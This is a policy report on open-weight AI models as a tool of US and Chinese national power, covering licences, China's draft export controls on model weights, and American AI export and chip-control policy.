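# Open-source AI as a tool of national power, and its effect on the AI race

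## What is an open-weight model, and why do states care who releases it?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make the model work, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only as a service. Governments, above all those of China and the United States, now take a close interest in who releases open-weight models. In a paper for the research institute RAND, *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) note that both countries' national AI plans call for open models. They argue that these models are becoming a critical part of how each country wields soft power, which is influence through attraction and goodwill rather than threats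 or payment. How much soft power a country can gain this way depends on what the developer gives away by publishing a model and what it keeps.

### Weights, code and data

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a long chain of arithmetic. The weights are the numbers in that arithmetic. During training, a computer adjusts them over a vast number of examples until the model does what its developers want. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (a near-synonym of weights), and the download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That fits on a consumer hard drive, though running the model takes far more hardware than a household owns.

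Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and anyone who downloads the weights gets the product of that spending for free. The report ranks models by how open they are. The least open are those a developer keeps for its own use. Next are models that outsiders can reach through an API (an application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another), such as Anthropic's Claude 4. Models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are more open. The most open are a few models, such as BLOOM from the BigScience research project, whose developers also published data and code.

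Only the far end of that scale is open source in the strict sense. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Users must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. For that they need the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it cannot lawfully share, but must describe it.

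Few well-known models meet the definition of open source. Meta long promoted Llama as open source while keeping its training data private and restricting its use, as The Decoder pointed out when the definition appeared. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, says that most models called open source should be called "open-weight". Officials and journalists often use the two terms interchangeably. The difference matters for national power because someone with only the weights can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it, and so must either rely on the developer for the next generation or pay to train their own.

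### Licences

*moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Moonshot AI's page for the model on the sharing website Hugging Face, gives a good example of current terms for open-weight models. Anyone may use, copy, modify, distribute and sell K3 free of charge, with two conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions.

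The licence for the previous generation, K2, imposed only the naming requirement, so Moonshot tightened its terms within a year. Interconnected, a technology blog, called the $20 million threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. K3 also falls outside the strict definition of open source, because the clause requires some users to ask permission. Willison credited Moonshot for consistently using the term "open weight" instead.

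Other developers set different limits on commercial use. Amazon lets firms build its Ergo model into commercial products for free, subject to an acceptable use policy, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). The Chinese company MiniMax forbids commercial use of its M2.7 model without its written permission, according to the developers' website BestHub. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), includes the caution that restrictions on use can be hard to enforce. A cloud company with lawyers and a public price list will probably comply, but an anonymous downloader may not.

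### After the download

Moonshot at first offered K3 only through its own service. Krywko reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. On 27 July it published the weights, which let other companies run K3 on their own chips and spread the model despite Moonshot's shortage. That day, Willison found seven providers selling K3 on OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to many different models, and most charged the same price as Moonshot.

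Third-party hosting also changes who receives users' data. Amazon's Bedrock platform offers models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and customers who use them there send their requests to Amazon's machines rather than the Chinese developer's. Other users run the weights on their own hardware. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, stresses that this private use does not appear in billing records, so every count of who uses which model is incomplete.

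Users can also train the model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. This is called fine-tuning, and it takes much less skill, money and compute (processing power) than training from scratch. The resulting model is called a derivative, and it can be proprietary. Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor programming tool, built a proprietary coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. An open-weight model can therefore end up inside a closed product whose users don't know which model it was built on.

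Distillation is a different technique, though people often confuse the two. A developer sends many questions to another, usually more capable, model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This does not require the stronger model's weights, so it also works on closed models, through the same API that paying customers use. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of distilling American models. Moonshot denied it, and several AI researchers doubted the accusation was technically plausible, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). Closed developers have since made distillation harder, partly by hiding the reasoning their models write before answering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

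Distillation affects the lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. The lag varies by capability. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months for cyber skills (cited in Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If the lag is short, a state that keeps its best models closed holds its advantage only briefly.

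### What the developer gives up

A developer that publishes weights cannot take them back. Hugging Face can delete a file from its site, which stops casual users, but anyone with a copy can still share it elsewhere. Some developers release weights without a central host, as the French company Mistral did when it distributed Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Flaws are also harder to correct in an open-weight model, because the developer can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it, whereas the operator of a closed model can fix it for all users at once.

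A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to monitor how people use the model. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of NTIA's 2024 report, includes an example that OpenAI gave the US government. OpenAI and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using OpenAI's closed models, and OpenAI argued that it could not have done so if the weights had been public. NTIA also inferred from this that hostile states might use closed models even when open ones are available.

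Finally, users can remove the safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can train them to stop refusing. Users of closed models sometimes get around safeguards too, but the company can watch for this and suspend their accounts. Tse and colleagues say the largest models need so much hardware and expertise that the risk of deliberate misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups. They add that safeguards can also weaken by accident when somebody fine-tunes a model on harmless data.

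### Attraction, dependence and denial

A technology can serve a state in three ways. The first is attraction, where the state earns goodwill by giving away something useful. From 1958 the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of freeze-dried smallpox vaccine to the worldwide eradication campaign, which brought it credit well outside its own bloc. The second is dependence, where others come to need something that the state can withhold. For about two weeks in January 2009, Russia cut off the gas it piped to Europe through Ukraine, and countries with no other supplier ran short. The third is denial, where the state keeps a rival from having the technology at all. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies ran a committee called CoCom, which listed the machine tools, computers and other goods that their firms could not sell to the Soviet bloc.

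Open weights are well suited to winning influence by attraction because they are free to obtain, and a poor country or a small firm can adapt them to its own language or trade without asking permission. Chinese officials and state media describe them in these terms. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, presents the releases as a way to close an "intelligence gap" for less developed nations, in contrast to an oligopoly of closed Western companies. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping argued that China's approach was fairer, according to GZERO Media.

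It is harder to make another state dependent through a published model than through a gas pipeline. Russia could shut off the gas, but Moonshot cannot shut off a copy of K3 that someone else has downloaded. Any leverage (the ability to change another state's behaviour by threatening to withhold or alter something it relies on) has to come from what the developer still controls. It can keep its next model closed, release it under a stricter licence, cut off its own hosted service, or refuse the separate agreement that a large cloud company needs. Users who have built their software around one family of models would find it expensive to switch, but they could keep using the version they have. Uren reports that a congressional study of November 2026 calls the spread of Chinese models a "deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence", but he finds the study vague about the specific security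 risks. American firms may well come to rely on cheap Chinese models, but that would not necessarily give Beijing much to threaten them with.

Publishing a model is nearly the opposite of denying it to a rival, since the rival can download it like everyone else. Open release affects denial only indirectly, by weakening someone else's efforts to restrict access to AI. A country that Washington shuts out of closed American models can turn to an open Chinese one, and a government that restricts chips to slow a rival's AI may find that its own companies are giving that rival finished models.

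In 2024 the US government worried that rival countries could benefit from American open-weight models. President Biden had ordered a study of open weights in October 2023, and NTIA collected 332 public comments before it reported the following July. At that time many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, so the agency wrote mainly about what foreigners might do with American weights. It said "countries of concern" could avoid the cost of training, learn from the models' design, and use the models for military and intelligence work, which would undercut US controls on chip exports. According to one comment NTIA cited, Chinese laboratories had already used the architecture of Meta's Llama to train models of similar performance.

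The agency also listed benefits, which were wider use of American models, closer ties with allies and developing countries, and more say over global norms. It expected that foreign states with access to good American models might not build their own industry, so it was hoping for their dependence as much as their goodwill. It admitted that nobody knew how much open weights added to a rival's military research. NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time" but should monitor them, partly by tracking the lag.

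Since then the positions have largely reversed. By late 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, and Hedlin names Z.AI's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Most models at the frontier (the most capable in existence) were American and closed. In late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of many tests, with 65 points, against 47 for the best Chinese model, according to Tom's Hardware. Some American companies also release open-weight models. OpenAI released two in August 2025, and UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026) reports that Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family. Amazon released Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026. In CNA's *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference*, an Amazon vice-president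 said that no American company of Amazon's reputation had been offering such a model. In China, Alibaba kept the weights of at least one model, Qwen 3.6-Plus, private and sold access through an API, according to BestHub.

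## Is open release Chinese state policy or company strategy?

Chinese companies began publishing their models mainly for commercial reasons. The government encouraged them but does not appear to have ordered any of them to do it. It moved to tighten control in October 2026, when its Commerce Ministry proposed that companies get an export licence before publishing their largest models, but promised to grant those licences automatically.

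### What companies gain

Chinese developers started out behind American ones and had to persuade foreign customers to trust them. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, calls openness their "secret sauce" because they gained trust and worldwide use by publishing weights and architectures, though they gave up revenue to do so. A customer who has the weights can test the model at length before relying on it.

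Researchers at these companies also care about their reputations. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI and the DigiChina project, describes open release as a way for them to gain credibility in the global AI community. That credibility presumably helps the companies hire.

Outside developers also improve a published model for free. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 derivatives on six benchmarks. In every size class, the best derivatives repeatedly matched or beat the official models, and their advantage was largest among small models. But with more than nine derivatives for every official model, some would have scored higher by luck, and amateurs sometimes tune a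 model to do well on a benchmark. The original developer therefore probably benefits less than the scores suggest.

Alibaba has the clearest way to make money from releasing models openly. It is China's leading cloud provider, so it can give away its Qwen models and charge businesses for the computers and services they use to run them. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud of their own and work with clients who use other companies' computers. Meinhardt and colleagues think it is not yet clear how lucrative any of these strategies will be.

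A company may also release a free model to hurt its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models, and a free model of nearly the same quality limits what they can charge. A company that earns its money from cloud computing loses much less when model prices fall. This motive is easier to infer than to document, since a company has little reason to announce it.

Finally, American export controls leave Chinese companies short of advanced chips. A company that can't serve all its users can publish its model's weights and let others supply the computers to run it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

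Chinese companies change their release terms as their business changes, which is what we would expect if they publish for business reasons. DeepSeek limited large-scale commercial use of its V3 model in December 2024, then released R1 a month later under the MIT licence, which allows almost anything. Alibaba dropped restrictions between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3. Meinhardt and colleagues found that the success of permissively licensed models put pressure on other developers to release openly. In 2026 some companies became more restrictive. Alibaba kept Qwen 3.6-Plus closed, and Moonshot tightened its licence for K3 in the same month that President Xi Jinping called for more open source. Moonshot is unlikely to have done that if it were under state instruction to be as open as possible.

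### What the state contributed before 2026

The best evidence for a state strategy is in the planning documents. The State Council, China's cabinet, encouraged open and collaborative innovation in its 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy. In its 2017 AI development plan, it promoted open source as a way to combine the work of universities, companies and government. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 made open source part of national digital strategy. All of these plans came before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, so officials were backing open source before companies had made a success of releasing AI models openly.

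But the plans did not bind anyone. Meinhardt and colleagues describe the plans' language as diverse and often vague. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, pursued a closed strategy for years after the 2017 plan, and its chief executive was among the most vocal Chinese advocates of proprietary models. The company changed course only in June 2025, when it openly released its Ernie 4.5 models, after DeepSeek had shown how much attention an open model could attract.

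State funding does not explain why Chinese AI companies publish their model weights, since Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all do so with different kinds of backers. Z.ai's investors include state entities, Moonshot's include Alibaba and Tencent, and the hedge fund High-Flyer funded DeepSeek. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, and China's premier, Li Qiang, invited its founder to a high-level meeting only after its V3 model had made the company well known.

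Meinhardt and colleagues nevertheless conclude that state support was a substantial cause of success, though not the only one. They found that the government mainly created favourable conditions rather than subsidising open-weight developers. It educated a large pool of engineers, funded public research and supported the construction of computing centres. Some local governments now give money specifically to AI projects that work with open-source communities. In 2025 the State Council encouraged universities to count open-source contributions alongside publications when assessing academics. The state is also a customer. By one count, at least 72 local government agencies had adopted versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025.

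Most of this help would have been just as useful to a closed developer. Good engineers and computing centres help explain why China has strong models, but not why companies give them away. The local grants and academic guidelines reward openness directly, but they are recent and seem too small to explain the decisions of Alibaba or DeepSeek.

The Chinese state has its own diplomatic interest in open release. The Foreign Ministry promoted open-source AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and the government did so again in a July 2025 action plan, which called for "equal rights to develop and use AI". Chinese diplomats have presented model sharing to African governments as a form of development cooperation, and they contrast this openness with American export controls. Their case depends on good open models, which private companies supply.

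The lack of a known government order does not show that the companies are free of political influence. In late 2020 the government began a severe crackdown on its technology companies, and some DeepSeek executives have reportedly been placed under travel restrictions. A Chinese company has good reason to do what officials praise without waiting to be told. Such pressure leaves few documents, so the record may understate it.

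### Did American chip controls push China towards openness?

Chinese developers' interest in open models may also be partly a response to US export controls. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports of chipmaking equipment and the most powerful AI chips to China. This gave Chinese developers who could not count on American technology more reason to want models they could run and alter themselves. Jin and colleagues looked for signs of this on GitHub, where programmers share code.

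The study counted forks, which are copies of a project that developers make in their own accounts, in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022, their expansion in October 2023, and a further revision in December 2024. For each event, it compared the number of forks with the number in the week before. It also compared China with the United States, and language-model projects with other projects, to separate the effect of the policies from general growth in GitHub activity.

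Weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the Chinese series and by 0.012 in the American one. The difference, 0.131, is about one extra copy of each project every seven or eight weeks. The gap was widest around events that directly restricted access to advanced chips.

There are several problems with reading this as cause and effect. The paper inferred each developer's location from the time of day, assigning activity with an hour stamp of up to 17 to China and all later activity to the United States. GitHub's public records use universal time, and if the paper kept to it, a programmer working in New York at ten in the morning or in Berlin at noon would count as being in China.

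Some of the copying in the five-week window may also reflect excitement about a new model rather than a reaction to export controls. DeepSeek published V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the four events. Comparing language-model projects with other projects can't remove this effect, because V3 would have raised interest in language models specifically.

Jin and colleagues describe an association, not a cause. They found that both governments had policies in favour of open-source AI before the chip controls tightened, so the controls cannot be the origin of China's policy, though they may have strengthened it. Forks show only which projects developers pick up, so they cannot explain why a company decided to publish a model.

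There is better evidence that chip shortages changed how Chinese companies build models. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier American limits. Chinese papers on efficient training and on running models with less hardware also increased relative to American ones after 2022. That comparison uses the number of papers rather than their share of all AI research, so general growth in Chinese AI research could account for part of the increase. A company can also build an efficient model and still keep it closed.

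### The state's growing role in 2026

Xi endorsed open source in person when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Jin and colleagues quote him as calling on China and the world to "encourage open-source development and openness, cooperation and sharing". China has also sponsored a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li had proposed in Shanghai a year earlier. By October 2026 the Commerce Ministry was promising to ease technology exports among WAICO's members for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. Unlike open weights, these benefits are limited to member countries.

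China's Commerce Ministry was working on limits to openness while Xi was praising it. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), published on 22 July and drawing on a Financial Times report, described consultations between the ministry and major AI and chip companies about tighter export rules.

The government had already shown that it would intervene when Chinese AI technology was about to move abroad. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. According to ChinaTalk, the deal was undone after a review by the Commerce Ministry and a security review under the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry. Also in December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues saw no sign that policy on open models was about to change, but warned that a serious incident or a security threat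 could change it quickly.

### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a draft revision of the country's catalogue of export-controlled technologies. Companies may not export technologies the catalogue lists as prohibited, and they need a licence to export those it lists as restricted. The government has kept the catalogue since 2001 and in recent years has used it mainly for industries that China dominates, such as rare-earth processing and battery materials.

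The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts 6 prohibited and 17 restricted AI technologies in its guide, Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). One of the restricted entries covers the core technology of large models. This includes weights, checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for making training and use more efficient. A model falls under this entry if it meets any one of three tests:

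- The developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations.

No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had been trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order on AI. ChinaTalk, using estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the largest at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that threshold.

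The test of size already matters. Four Chinese models released since mid-2024 have more than 2 trillion parameters, among them Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. They can pass this test while falling far short of the first because many Chinese companies use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on any one word. A common estimate of training compute is

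compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

where active parameters are those in use at any one time and tokens are words or pieces of words. Another of the four models, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which its name indicates that 95 billion are active. If Alibaba trained it on 35 trillion tokens (an assumption for the sake of the example), the estimate comes to about 2 × 10^25 operations. With all 2.4 trillion parameters active, it would come to 5 × 10^26, well over the threshold. A rule based on compute alone would therefore miss most of China's largest models.

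ChinaTalk points out that companies could avoid the size test by building slightly smaller models. But Alibaba, at least, announced plans in September for larger models, with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

The top-ten test is the vaguest. It covers overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency and the number of requests users send worldwide, and the ministries don't specify a ranking. A cheap and popular model could qualify on usage alone, even if it is far less capable than the best models.

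A model's training data can also bring it under export control. Under the draft, a company could not export a model trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category. It would need a licence to export one trained on "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. There are exceptions, such as for important data that is lawfully public. The Straits Times treats important data and the 2-trillion threshold as conditions that must both be met. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat them as separate grounds for control, and ChinaTalk reads the thresholds the same way. Their readings of the draft are more detailed and probably right.

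The way a company supplies its model matters as much as the model itself. The ministry set out the distinctions in a question-and-answer statement, which is reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). For a model that meets one of the thresholds, they work out as follows:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Export, with an automatic licence promised |
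| Shares weights or methods that are already public | Exempt |
| Gives unpublished weights to a foreign customer | Export, needs a licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Exempt |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | Exempt |

An ordinary licence takes two steps. Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规*, a legal guide that predates this draft, explains that a company must apply to its provincial commerce department and pass a technical review before it signs a contract. After signing, it applies for the licence. Officials decide case by case, and the public cannot look up the results. The procedure suits a sale to a known buyer, but a company that puts weights on a public website has no buyer or contract.

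The ministry therefore promises automatic licences for open-source release, which would in most cases let companies export as soon as they file. Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that this is still a proposal and that companies should not treat it as an exemption already in force.

### Publishing a 2.8-trillion-parameter model under the rule

Suppose a Chinese company finishes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters after the rule takes effect in its present form. The model's weights would be restricted technology because it has more than 2 trillion parameters, whatever its training compute or ranking. K3 is the same size but would be exempt because its weights are already public.

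The company must then make sure that no outright ban applies. If it trained the model on core data, it cannot export the weights. The model's capabilities also matter, because the draft prohibits the export of certain AI technology for generating malicious code and restricts technology for finding software vulnerabilities. A strong general-purpose coding model may be able to do some of both. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to look at a system's technical performance, actual functions and intended uses rather than its label, which is a difficult judgement for the developer of such a model.

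If there is no ban, the company files for an automatic licence. The exemption for public technology does not apply yet because the weights are not public. If the ministry keeps its promise, the company can publish almost immediately. The published weights are then exempt, but the company's unpublished training code and checkpoints remain restricted.

Cloud companies that want to offer the model on the day of its release may need the weights before they are public. Sharing the weights early looks like a private export of restricted technology, and the ministry did not mention this case in its answers.

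The company could avoid this by keeping the weights in China and selling access through an API, which would need no technology export licence. The draft therefore makes a closed service slightly easier to offer abroad than an open model, although the ministry says it wants to encourage open source. Filing would also give officials advance notice of a release, which cannot be reversed once it happens. They may never block one, but filing would give them a routine opportunity to do so, which they now lack.

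### The registration duty

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November 2026, and it is unclear whether the ministries have since adopted a final version. Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the revision as a draft in their guide of 17 November, but they worked from documents published up to 17 October.

One requirement in the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, and until the final catalogue comes into force, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases. It also covers exports that were already under way on 16 October.

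The government is requiring registration, not a licence. ChinaTalk could find no earlier revision of the catalogue in which the government required registration while the rules were still in draft. It believes officials want better data before they decide what to license. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open release.

DeepSeek and MiniMax have reportedly registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays this from a 22 October post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of China's state broadcaster. If the post is accurate, companies are registering open releases, and at least two got through the process within six days. But the account belongs to the state, which had an interest in calming fears of an export ban. The post did not report how many other companies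 had registered or whether officials had delayed any of them.

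## How does the United States combine open models with export controls and alliances?

Since July 2025 the US government has promoted American AI abroad, including open-weight models, while limiting China's access to AI chips. Little of this policy applies directly to open-weight models. Officials have praised American open models but focused mostly on exporting packages of chips, cloud services and software. They have also threatened Chinese developers of open-weight models several times, but had not penalised any by November 2026.

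### The AI Action Plan

President Trump launched his AI Action Plan at a summit in Washington on 23 July 2025. The British think tank Chatham House called the plan's turn towards open-source AI a surprise, and a possible opportunity for middle powers such as the UK, in *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025). Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that American developers shared. A year earlier, NTIA had concluded only that the government should not restrict open weights for the time being, whereas under the new plan the government would promote them.

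The administration gives practical and strategic reasons for supporting open models in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in full in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Start-ups can use open models without depending on a closed provider, businesses and governments can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and academics need the weights for their experiments. Open models could also become global standards in some areas of business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value", so the administration argues that the United States needs "leading open models founded on American values".

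The measures are modest by comparison. Developers would still decide whether to publish their models. The government would help start-ups and academics obtain compute, partly by encouraging a market where they could buy computing time without long contracts. It would also expand a National Science Foundation pilot that gives researchers access to computers, data and models, and NTIA would encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models.

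None of these measures pays a company to train a large model and publish it. An American company still needs a commercial reason to give its model away, and companies that mainly sell something else, such as Amazon and Nvidia, are the most likely to have one.

In the plan's foreign policy section, the administration proposes exporting the "full AI technology stack" (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It argues that these countries will otherwise come to depend on America's rivals. It also wants to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". Releasing open-weight models helps spread American technology to allies but makes free-riding harder to stop, because rivals can download the models too.

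The proposed alliance involves pressure as well as attraction. The administration expects its partners to adopt American export controls and not to "backfill", which means selling China what American companies are barred from selling it. If partners backfill, the administration would use the Foreign Direct Product Rule and secondary tariffs. The rule extends US export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Secondary tariffs punish a country for trading with another country.

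Later strategy documents have not consistently included open weights. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reviewed the national security technology strategy that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published in August 2026. The 24-page strategy listed 15 critical technology areas and 12 subfields under AI, but did not mention open weights or open-source software. OSTP said the lists were not comprehensive and still had to produce a separate plan for AI, so the omission is only weak evidence that officials had lost interest.

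### The export programme

On the day he launched the plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which directs the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages. The department asked for public comments in October 2025 and set out its rules the following April in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal.

Consortia of companies apply for approval of their packages. Each package must cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for fields such as health or farming. An American company must lead the consortium, and at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should come from manufacturing in the United States. Companies from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, may not take part.

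The rules for models treat open weights differently from closed ones. Normally, Americans must own and control at least 51 per cent of the company that owns the model. With an open-weight model, a foreign developer's ownership does not matter as long as an American-owned company deploys, adapts, secures and supports the model. This makes sense because whoever runs an open-weight model controls it in practice. However, the department will not approve any consortium that uses an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. Here is how the rules would apply to some typical cases:

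| Model in the package | Eligible? |
|---|---|
| American closed model | Yes |
| French closed model | Only by special exception, in a package for France |
| French open-weight model that an American company deploys and supports | Yes |
| Chinese open-weight model that an American company deploys and supports | No |
| American model built by fine-tuning a Chinese one | Unclear, since the clause covers models "developed by" Chinese entities and does not mention derivatives |

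The department's rules exclude Chinese models even when an American company hosts them and can keep customers' data away from the models' developers. Protecting data therefore can't be the department's only aim. It also wants American companies to stop spreading Chinese technology.

The rules permit open-weight models without favouring them. A consortium can supply a closed model for the model layer, which foreign customers can use only through a hosted service. The choice between open and closed models matters a great deal to a foreign government because a provider can cut off a hosted service. A government that has the weights may still need American chips and technical support.

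The International Trade Administration, which runs the programme within the Commerce Department, offers approved consortia priority in export licence reviews, priority access to federal credit, and direct advocacy with foreign governments. The Action Plan names the Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, among the agencies that should help complete deals. This kind of credit is mainly useful for hardware, since a health ministry can download a free model without a loan but may need one to buy the servers that run it. Export finance could therefore help American open models indirectly, if consortia choose to include them.

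Companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline of 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the department approved 33 consortia. Some companies lead more than one, so there are 19 lead companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Approval gives a consortium government help in finding customers, not a contract, so the number of consortia does not yet measure influence abroad.

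A second kind of application, for companies pursuing a particular foreign deal, was due to open on 30 November. These companies need to supply only the layers the customer wants. An American company could in principle use this route to install an open-weight model on servers that a foreign government already owns.

Officials have also renamed the programme the American SI Exports Program and now write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. The programme's five layers have not changed, so the new term does not refer to a new or more capable kind of system.

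On 15 November the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration would soon name more than two dozen "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* lists the benefits as faster export licences, support for overseas operations and federal financing. These come from the export programme's website and are much the same as what the programme offers, so the national champions list may be part of it rather than a separate policy. These accounts don't link the status to publishing weights, and OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money mainly from closed models.

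The term is confusing because the April rules already use "National Champion Enterprises" for something else. In those rules, it means foreign companies that the department may, as an exception, allow to supply the main hardware or the AI models in a package for their own country. The exception lets an ally buy an American package without giving up its own leading AI company.

America's alliances matter more to its chip policy than to its policy on open models. Pax Silica, a coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025 with partners including Japan and South Korea, deals mainly with supply chains for minerals, chips and data centres. It supports hardware export controls but gives its members no particular reason to publish models.

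### Controls on chips and on weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Trump's Commerce Department never enforced it, and formally repealed it in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This new rule took effect on 19 November and also tightened limits on Chinese companies' access to American chips in data centres abroad. The law firm Holland & Knight confirms in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that the repeal removed the specific control on model weights.

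In October China proposed requiring export licences for the weights of its largest models. About a month later, in November, the United States dropped its own licence requirement for weights and relied more heavily on controlling chips. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods that few companies can make, while weights are files that anyone can copy.

Washington can still restrict closed models in other ways. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and both went offline worldwide for 18 days. *Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, describes this as the discovery of a "kill switch". The institute argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight alternatives and undermined the effort to get other countries to adopt American AI.

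The shutdown showed that the US government has leverage over foreign companies that use American hosted models. Companies that relied on either model lost access because of a decision in Washington, but they would have kept an open-weight model running on their own servers. Using this power also makes customers more cautious about American hosted services, and the administration can't easily sell allies reliable access while reserving the right to cut it off.

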